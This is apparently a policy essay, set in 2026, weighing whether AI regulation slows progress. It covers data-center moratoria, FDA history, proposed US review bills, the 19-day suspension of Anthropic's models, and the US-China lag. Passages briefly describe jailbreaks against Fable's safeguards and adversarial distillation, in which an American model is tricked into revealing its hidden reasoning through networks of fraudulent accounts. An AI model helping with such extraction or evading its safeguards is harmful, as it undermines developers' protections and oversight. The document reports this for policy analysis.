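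Demand is the largest difference between data centers and nuclear plants. Many utilities no longer needed the reactors they had ordered, but a delayed data center will probably still have a customer. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that demand remains strong and that buildings with permits and power are becoming more valuable. Delayed data centers may therefore still be built, as long as demand lasts. If spending on AI fell sharply, delayed projects would be the easiest to abandon.

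### The data-center restrictions of 2026

In 2026 many American communities and several states tried to restrict data centers, mainly because of electricity bills, water, noise and land use. These attempts are the closest thing to a practical test of whether regulation can slow the construction of AI infrastructure, although few of their supporters were thinking about the safety of frontier models.

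The Texas entries in the table draw on National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* and KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026), and the New York entry draws on WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). ERCOT operates the main Texas grid.

| Restriction | What stopped | Main exemptions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, grid | ERCOT's connection study, and approvals to switch on data centers of 75 megawatts or more | sites already approved to connect, sites with their own power, areas outside ERCOT | from 3 August, with no public sign of an end by 28 November |
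| Texas, permits | state environmental permits for data centers | not stated | 21 September to 16 November |
| New York | state environmental permits above 50 megawatts | hospitals, research centers, education | one year from 14 July |
| Local ballot measures | construction, often above 25 megawatts | in many cases, projects with existing approvals | from 180 days to permanent |

New York's order was the first statewide pause. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but the governor vetoed it, and 15 states were considering bans in July, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). New York is a small market for new projects, with six in planning in February. Loudoun County in Virginia, the state with the most data centers, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits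 pending ERCOT audit*.

Texas matters more because so much construction was planned there. In August, two days after the order, BloombergNEF forecast that the grid pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand, nearly 20% of the American pipeline, and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to POWER's *Batch Zero*. Many reports cite a larger figure, 474 gigawatts, which is more than five times the most electricity the Texas grid has ever supplied at once. That figure counts requests to connect, many of which were speculative. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put only 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 projects from the study.

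On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, by the National Law Review's count. Other tallies differ because they cover other dates or kinds of measure. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a Ballotpedia count of 46 restrictive results out of 47 decided during the year. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes all the restrictive results as bans or complete halts. The National Law Review's account is more convincing because it gives the thresholds and time limits, and many measures let smaller centers go ahead. A few are severe, such as a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on centers using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026).

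### Did projects stop or move?

Some data center projects clearly stopped. In Monterey Park, California, a company withdrew its plan for a data center of about 50 megawatts after long opposition, and voters then permanently banned data centers in June, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The developers in both Monterey Park and Upper Sandusky gave up before the vote, so the public campaign probably mattered more than the ban.

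Work continued at Texas sites that already had approvals and power. Kern cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the last two buildings at Abilene came online around 1 November, in the middle of both pauses, though Oracle has not confirmed this. Chevron also went ahead with a power plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. Once the state resumed issuing permits, the first one for a data center appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

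The exemption for sites with their own power gave developers a way around the pause. Suppliers of gas and generators expected uncertainty about the grid to increase demand for their products, according to New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls*, though they had a commercial interest in that forecast. The Texas Observer's *With Texas' Data Center Boom, Uncertainty Is the Business Plan* reports that developers were already planning about 38 gigawatts of on-site power in July, before the pause. The order therefore can't have caused the trend, though it may have strengthened it. There is still little evidence that projects moved to other states or abroad, and four months is too short to expect much.

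The pause did give the state information. Before it, Texas regulators asked 377 data-center companies about their water and power use, and only 28 answered, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Once a grid connection depended on answering, 95% of projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Projects could then choose whether to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, and only six of more than 400 agreed. AI regulators who rely on voluntary disclosure could also get few responses.

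The restrictions may last longer, since Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium in Texas when she takes office in January. Even so, local bans seem more likely to change where and when companies build than to stop frontier training, because developers need only a few very large sites and can look for places that welcome them. A shortage of data centers also favours companies that already have them, so small developers that rent compute may suffer more than the leading companies, whose models most worry supporters of delay.

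### What drug approval shows about review before sale

Medicines are a closer comparison for model releases than reactors are. A drug company spends years on research and testing, then waits for a regulator to decide whether it may sell the drug. From 1938, American law let a company sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere, Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. It also gave the agency more control over trials on people.

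In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 amendments. Introductions fell from an average of about 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 afterwards, while his model predicted no such drop. He also checked whether demand for new drugs fell as doctors gained experience with them, as it should if many did not work. He found little sign that the law had removed much waste, and concluded that patients lost more from missing out on new drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones.

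Critics pointed out that new drug introductions had already been falling since the late 1950s, and that counting new drugs gives a breakthrough and a minor variant equal weight. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where rules tightened less. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the 1962 amendments must therefore explain much of the fall, though regulation probably explains a large part of the rest.

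Peltzman's use of sales to judge effectiveness is also doubtful, because doctors and patients often cannot tell whether a drug works without a controlled trial. The FDA later reviewed 3,443 products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and judged 1,051 of them ineffective. The amendments probably reduced innovation, but Peltzman seems to have underestimated their benefits.

By the 1980s drug companies often waited two years or more for a decision from the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge them fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency promised to decide most standard applications within 12 months and urgent ones within six. It hired about 600 people, and by the late 1990s typical approval times had fallen to little more than a year. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter et al., 2003) found that the number of staff affected approval times, while the source of their funding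 made little difference. Much of the earlier delay therefore came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the time careful review required.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a model review takes ten specialists three months, and developers submit 12 models a year. The agency needs 30 specialists to keep up. With 20, it can finish only eight reviews a year, so after two years it has a backlog of eight models, a full year's work. A model submitted then would take more than a year to get through review, longer than many models stay competitive, even though the safety standard hasn't changed. Specialists who can test frontier models are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government does.

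Deadlines prevent this only if the agency has enough people to meet them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Reviewers under time pressure may have approved drugs they would otherwise have examined further, but difficult applications might also take longer to review and involve riskier drugs.

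A law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Before 1962, a US drug company could start selling in that case, and Amodei's proposal to let a developer proceed if the authority is slow resembles that rule. The rule protects developers from an understaffed agency, but it also lets a government weaken the review by cutting the agency's budget. If a missed deadline counts as a refusal instead, the same cut would block new models.

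Drug regulation also starts earlier in development than a pre-release review of AI would. A company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people, and it earns almost nothing from an unapproved drug. An AI developer can still use an unapproved model to build a better one, so a regulator that copied only the final stage of drug approval would leave the model's most valuable use unregulated.

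## How much delay do AI reviews cause?

No law in force in the United States requires AI developers to get approval before releasing a model, whereas drug companies must wait for the FDA before selling a new medicine. Most of the delay that people argue about would come from bills that Congress has not passed. The main exception is a June 2026 government order that took two of Anthropic's models offline for 19 days.

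### Rules in force and rules proposed

The three state laws on frontier models mainly require disclosure. Scott Alexander writes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the California and New York laws require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and test whether their models could help someone hack infrastructure or make a biological weapon. Developers must tell the government if a model could, and they may not punish employees who report violations. Illinois also became the first state to require annual independent audits, according to ML Strategies.

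The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Developers can release such a model without approval, but the European Commission can later make them restrict or withdraw it within the EU.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What developers must do | Can it hold up a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents | No |
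| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect in January 2027 | much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | passed in 2026 | much the same, with an outside audit every year | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model for an unlimited time |
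| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | in force | nothing, but they may give the government early access | Only if the developer agrees, for up to 30 days |
| White House accord | signed in September 2026, voluntary | set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, in committee | give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release | Yes, for 30 days, or 60 with an extension |
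| FRONTIER Act | House bill | publish a safety framework, pay for yearly audits, report incidents | In an emergency, for up to 45 days, then up to 90 at a time |
| Anthropic's draft bill | private draft | test models, publish safety plans, admit outside evaluators | Only if a federal judge agrees |
| Senate negotiators' draft | no text published by mid-September | design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Yes, details undecided |
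| S.2938 | Senate bill | give information to an Energy Department testing programme | Yes, until the developer complies |

The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), comes closest to a federal review. It provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The head of the NSA decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

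The 30 days come before a developer shares the model with partners such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the public may wait longer if those partners then get early access. But a developer could avoid any delay by giving the government access while its own tests are still running.

A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days for review, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR Group. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued the longer period would slow product releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that major developers may decline to take part or that the review may be too short to find the risks.

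The White House accord adds no waiting period. The Associated Press reported in September that the six companies that signed it are to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court.

### The bills that could stop a model

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before releasing it or a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to give the agency information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer thinks outside testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

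If a developer submits a model on 1 March, the NSA has until 31 March to evaluate it, or until 30 April with the extension. If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, much as drug companies could before 1962. If the NSA finishes on time and recommends changes, the developer must generally make them before release. The 60-day maximum therefore limits the evaluation but not the total delay. If the evaluation took all 60 days and the changes took another six weeks, the developer would wait more than 100 days.

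The delay would also depend on what counts as a substantial modification. Developers update their models often, and if most updates needed their own review, a company could have several versions waiting at once.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model in an emergency. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a much broader draft on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated 22 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. By November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, as Crowell & Moring report.

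The Secretary of Commerce could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. That order would lapse after 45 days at most, or after about 37 if the developer asked for a hearing on the first day. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it for up to 90 days at a time by finding again that the risk was imminent. A model could therefore be unavailable for 135 days before the first renewal. Except on constitutional grounds, the developer could not challenge the provisional order in court until a final one replaced it, and suing would not automatically suspend the order.

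Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to block an AI model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The text is private, but *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises it. The government could block a model only to prevent foreseeable harm in the near future that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that its developer can no longer control.

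The two bills have almost the same harm thresholds and differ mainly in what happens during a dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order stops the model before any hearing. If the developer asks for one, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would presumably stay in use until the judge ruled, which protects the developer from a mistaken order but delays action if the danger is real. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed AI incident has yet caused harm on the scale the bills describe. The power could still apply, because the test is whether such harm is foreseeable.

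Two Senate proposals would go further. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have. The other proposal, S.2938, would forbid developers to release an advanced AI system until they met the bill's requirements, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

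Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5, the company's most powerful model, with extra safeguards for public use. By Friday evening nobody outside the company could use either model.

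The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

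The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. The bureau can also treat giving a foreigner in the United States access to a technology as an export. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that without seeing the letter, it was hard to tell how these powers covered access to a model over the internet.

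The government cited national security. According to NDTV Profit (2026), it was worried about jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and complained that the letter gave no specific details. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because neither side published enough about the flaw. McGuire also did not know whether the flaw needed fixing within half a day or the two sides could have taken more time to discuss it.

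About two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension began on 12 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

Fable 5 was also somewhat different when it returned. Anthropic had added safeguards against cyber misuse, according to MeriTalk. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) reports that Fable 5 now passed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8. The 19 days therefore do not capture the full loss to customers who had bought Fable 5 for programming.

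The length of the suspension is well documented. Unlike a pre-release review, the order kept some of Anthropic's own engineers from using the models, but it is unknown how much research work the company lost as a result.

The order also affected OpenAI, which was about to release GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the new models only to "a small group of trusted partners", but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default. The system was supposed to be voluntary under the executive order, but McGuire thought the Anthropic case showed that it was mandatory in practice. A company that has just seen its rival shut down for 19 days has a strong reason to accept a request to wait. Comparisons of statutes don't include such delays, because the law does not require them.

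McGuire also worried that if companies believe any powerful model may bring a sudden government order, investors may become less willing to fund the next one. He wanted the government to say in advance what it expects. The FRONTIER Act would do some of this by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But an order issued on other grounds, such as keeping a technology from foreigners, might still be lawful.

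### A 30-day review and a seven-week lead

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one capabilities index. It found that the developer with the best model kept first place for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up 61% of that time. But the best score rises by about 15 points a year, which is only about 1.2 points in 30 days.

The table shows the same calculation for other delays. The last row combines the longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act with one final order.

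| Length of delay | Share of a seven-week lead | Points on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as some in the industry wanted | 29% | 0.6 |
| 19 days, the Fable 5 suspension | 39% | 0.8 |
| 30 days, the executive order | 61% | 1.2 |
| 60 days, the American AI Security Act with its extension | 122% | 2.5 |
| 90 days, the draft order of May | 184% | 3.7 |
| 135 days, the FRONTIER Act before renewal | 276% | 5.5 |

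Suppose developer A finishes the best model on day 0, and its rival B finishes a better one on day 49. Without a review, A can sell the best model for 49 days. If A has to wait 30 days for a review and B doesn't, A has only 19 days. During the 30 days A loses, customers are choosing suppliers and reporters are writing about whoever is in front, so the loss could matter a great deal to A even if B's model is only slightly better.

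If both developers wait 30 days, A releases its model on day 30 and B on day 79, so A keeps its 49-day lead. A compulsory review therefore hurts the leader much less than a voluntary one that its rival refuses. Under the American AI Security Act, however, the NSA could extend one review and not the other. If it spent 60 days reviewing A's model and 30 reviewing B's, A's lead would again be only 19 days. Developers thus have reason to care about how evenly the NSA treats them as well as about the average wait.

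These are all one-off delays, so the rate of progress stays the same. If A finishes a new model every four months, it goes through nine reviews in three years, but the delays do not add up to 270 days, because A works on each model while the NSA reviews the previous one. They would add up only if A had to wait for each review to end before starting the next model, or if the NSA built up a backlog.

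The index only roughly measures what users lose. It rises in jumps when developers release new models, so a 30-day delay may hold back no points in one month and several in another. A small gain can also include a major new ability, such as finding flaws in software.

### What compliance costs

Review takes money and staff as well as time. Alexander estimates that the current safety rules add about 1% to the cost of training a frontier model. He started with two non-profits that test such models, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work itself, because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would be at most about a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay add more to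 the bill than the tests do, and suggested a figure ten times higher, which gives the 1%. He expected the next round of rules to include outside audits and location checks on chips, and to add perhaps another 1%.

He equates a tenfold difference in compute with one to two years of progress, which allows that cost to be converted into a delay. If progress follows the logarithm of compute, a company that can afford 2% less of it falls behind by ln(1.02)/ln(10), or about 0.9%, of that period, which is three to six days. If the burden were 10%, the delay would be 15 to 30 days. A constant percentage burden delays every model by about the same amount, much as a fixed review period does. On these figures, one 30-day review would delay a model more than all the disclosure rules combined.

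Alexander's estimate depends on conversations with a few people and a guess about the price of one model. He made it before anyone had proposed the 2026 reviews, so it should not be quoted as an estimate for them. It covers only rules for developers. He thinks rules for users of AI can do more damage, citing a 2024 Colorado law that requires yearly assessments from institutions that use AI to make decisions. Such a law could discourage a school or small business from using AI, but it would hardly slow the training of frontier models.

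Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but not with his conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that a company cannot separate safety work from everything else it does. Engineers have to wait for answers and change their plans, so the whole company tries new ideas more slowly. He compares this to Facebook's legal department, which has about 2.5% of the company's employees (2,000 of 80,000) but, in his view, slows the business by far more than that. He also suspects that the young researchers AI companies most want to hire would dislike more compliance work.

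Krishnan is probably right that direct spending understates the burden. The nuclear cost studies also found that much of the cost of regulation came from supervision and waiting. But the people Alexander consulted had already raised his first figure tenfold to allow for complexity and delay, and Krishnan offers no measurement to show that this was too little. Facebook's lawyers also deal with contracts, privacy and lawsuits, so the number of lawyers is a poor guide to what a safety review would cost. Krishnan accepts that the legal department may prevent enough harm to justify the slowdown.

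His point about hiring may be wrong. A reader who knows many AI researchers replied that most of them want to build advanced AI responsibly and that many have moved to Anthropic for that reason. Krishnan also regards much safety work as ordinary engineering that companies must do anyway to make a product reliable. If so, the rules add less than the full cost of the tests, because developers would run many of them without a law.

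### Would the burden grow?

Krishnan expects rules to keep getting stricter, as he says they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Alexander accepts that campaigners start with small requests and move on to larger ones. American rules have partly followed that pattern. California required disclosure in 2025, Illinois added yearly audits in 2026, and in November two members of Congress proposed a compulsory review that could last twice as long as the voluntary one in June's executive order.

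But the federal government has also removed or weakened AI rules. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The White House cut the review period from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the final order, and the Commerce Department dropped its controls on Fable 5 after less than three weeks. So far, AI rules have depended more on who is in power than nuclear rules did, and they have been both tightened and loosened. Most are too new for us to know whether governments will remove them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

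A law's details can make a ratchet more or less likely. Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would lapse unless the Secretary made a new finding, so keeping a restriction would take more effort than letting it end. Officials could raise, but not lower, the size at which a model or company comes under the law. The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for frontier models. A similar ban in the June draft would have ended after three years, but the July text's section on state laws has no end date. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, objected that the June version would turn existing state rules from a minimum into a maximum.

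A fixed threshold can have the opposite effect. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As developers use more compute, more models will exceed that threshold each year, and the law will apply to more companies even if Congress never changes it. Officials could prevent this by raising the threshold, but they would then have to defend the decision if a newly exempt model caused harm.

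The American AI Security Act would require the NSA to finish its evaluation within 60 days, even if it added a new test every month. The Act would not limit how many changes the NSA could recommend, and developers would have to make most of them before releasing a model. An agency that expects to be blamed for any dangerous model it lets through, as nuclear regulators expected to be blamed for accidents, has a reason to ask for more changes each year.

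## If the United States slowed down, would China slow down too?

China is unlikely to slow down by choice. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the American and Chinese governments both rejected Amodei's September 2026 call to pace frontier AI development, and the state-run China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

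Chinese developers might slow down even if American rules did not apply to them. They train on the outputs of American models, copy American methods and use American chips, so part of their speed depends on American companies. If that part is large, an American rule would slow both countries, but if it is small, the rule would mostly shrink the American lead.

### How far behind is China?

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

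The lag is the time since American models reached a Chinese model's current score. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so DeepSeek's model was about seven and a half months behind. This figure is imprecise because Epoch gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a range of 141.0 to 147.2. At the bottom of the range, it would be level with OpenAI's o3-mini of January 2025 and at least ten months behind. At the top, it would be just short of xAI's Grok 4 of July and less than five months behind. An average over many models is more reliable than any single comparison.

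Other estimates range from three to ten months. Those in the table come from Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* and *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

| Estimate, all from 2026 | Chinese lag in months |
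|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| Håvard Tveit Ihle, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Håvard Tveit Ihle, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Artificial Analysis scores, for Zhipu's GLM 5.2 | about 4 |
| CFR, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 6 to 8 |
| Researchers cited by Hindustan Times in October | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, for Zhipu's GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. When a test's questions are public, developers can train for them, perhaps without meaning to. Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that the American lead was nearly twice as large on tests whose questions are kept secret. The lowest estimates of the lead therefore probably overstate how good Chinese models are.

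Some comparisons use ratings instead of months. The Next Web (2026) reports from Stanford University's AI Index that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%". The figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard where people pick the better of two models' answers. In March, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's had 1,464. A percentage difference between these ratings means little, because the scale has no natural zero. Under the standard formula, a 39-point difference means that users prefer the leading model about 56% of the time. Many of their questions may be easy enough for either model, so the gap could be small on Arena but large in difficult research or programming.

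Release dates may also understate the lead. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It adds about two months for this, which would raise Epoch's average to about nine months. The two months are the article author's own estimate, since outsiders rarely know when a company finished a model.

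All these figures measure a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking gap, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower covers that distance as fast as the leader did. Suppose the leader scores 100 and has been gaining 12 points a year, while the follower scores 93. The backward-looking gap is seven months, but if the follower gains only 8 points a year, it will need ten and a half months to reach 100.

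The forward-looking gap matters more for a slowdown, but it is a forecast. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in March 2026. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Zhipu expected a Chinese equivalent by the end of the year, about nine months later. The think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027, about 11 months later. Both forecast gaps are longer than the usual backward-looking estimate.

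### What Chinese developers gain by following

ChinaTalk borrows the word "drafting" from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind and can keep up with less effort. In AI, drafting means any way a follower progresses faster or more cheaply because someone else went first.

Distillation, the best-documented of these, is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends an American model many questions and trains a new model to imitate the answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a security think tank in Washington, describes three other ways to use the American model. The developer can trick it into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, which makes especially good training material. The developer can also have it remove errors from other training data or grade the new model's attempts at hard problems.

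The follower saves money because American developers pay for the trial and error. According to Hindustan Times, those developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A distilled model can learn from the successful solutions without repeating all the failures. In one study, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

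In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek had used about 6.4 billion tokens for the imitation stage of its R1 model, so the three companies may have collected 23 to 62 times that many. In September, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages to five Chinese companies over five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million of them to one Alibaba campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

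These figures come from a company with a commercial interest, and nobody outside it has checked all of them. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. American companies do distil their own models, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do so with permission. The dispute is over distilling another company's models without its consent and disguising the activity. CNAS describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

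The copying of methods is harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho describes how academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some of them using several times less training compute. Knowing that something works tells a follower where to spend its effort. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs, talk at parties and write blog posts. They spread in both directions, since American developers read Chinese papers too. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

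Training material also gets cheaper with age. American developers pay high prices for new datasets and for reinforcement learning practice tasks. ChinaTalk reports that the sellers often offer the same material more widely and at much lower prices some months later. A follower can buy it then and spend the savings on something else.

Theft could matter more than any of this, since a company that stole a finished model's weights would immediately catch up with the model's developer. There is no good public estimate of how much Chinese developers have gained by stealing weights or research secrets. CNAS notes that distillation gets around the defences American companies have built against such theft, because it doesn't require the weights.

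### The 13-month estimate

The Institute for Progress has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up. According to ChinaTalk's description of the estimate, leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. If capabilities rise with compute as they have in the past, that advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead. The Institute used DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1 and other scarce evidence to estimate that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch measures.

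Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to 3.25 months under this estimate. Recovering half the lead therefore equals two doublings, or four times the compute. Ho separately concluded that distillation might make a developer's compute go "several-fold" further, but he relied partly on the same R1 experiments and called the evidence patchy. The gains he found varied enormously between tests.

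The 13-month estimate depends heavily on its two inputs. With Ho's figure of a tenfold compute gap, the same method would give a lead of about 11 months, and distillation would need to recover only about four months to produce the observed lag. Scott Alexander, as described earlier, equated a tenfold difference in compute with one to two years of progress. At that rate, a sixteenfold gap would be worth 14 to 29 months, and Chinese developers would be making up 8 to 22 of those months in some other way.

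Subtracting the observed lag from the predicted one also doesn't show why they differ. Chinese engineers may have made up some of the time themselves by getting more out of each chip. But in ChinaTalk's view, 6.5 months is too low an estimate for drafting as a whole, because it covers only distillation.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's steady lag is evidence of distillation. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind, which would fit a repeated cycle in which American companies release models and Chinese companies distill them and then release their own. But Ho attributes the steady lag to a compute gap that hasn't changed much. CNAS is cautious about inferring distillation from test results. Chinese models do best in science and programming, where distillation is probably easiest,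 but a company short of compute would also choose to develop those skills for commercial reasons.

### When the Americans began to cut off distillation

The safeguards that American companies introduced in 2026 come closer to an experiment. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to catch extraction attempts. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI said its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic may lose about 5 to 7% of its revenue because of its safeguards, according to Hindustan Times.

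Zhipu, now called Z.AI, then missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another source said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead.

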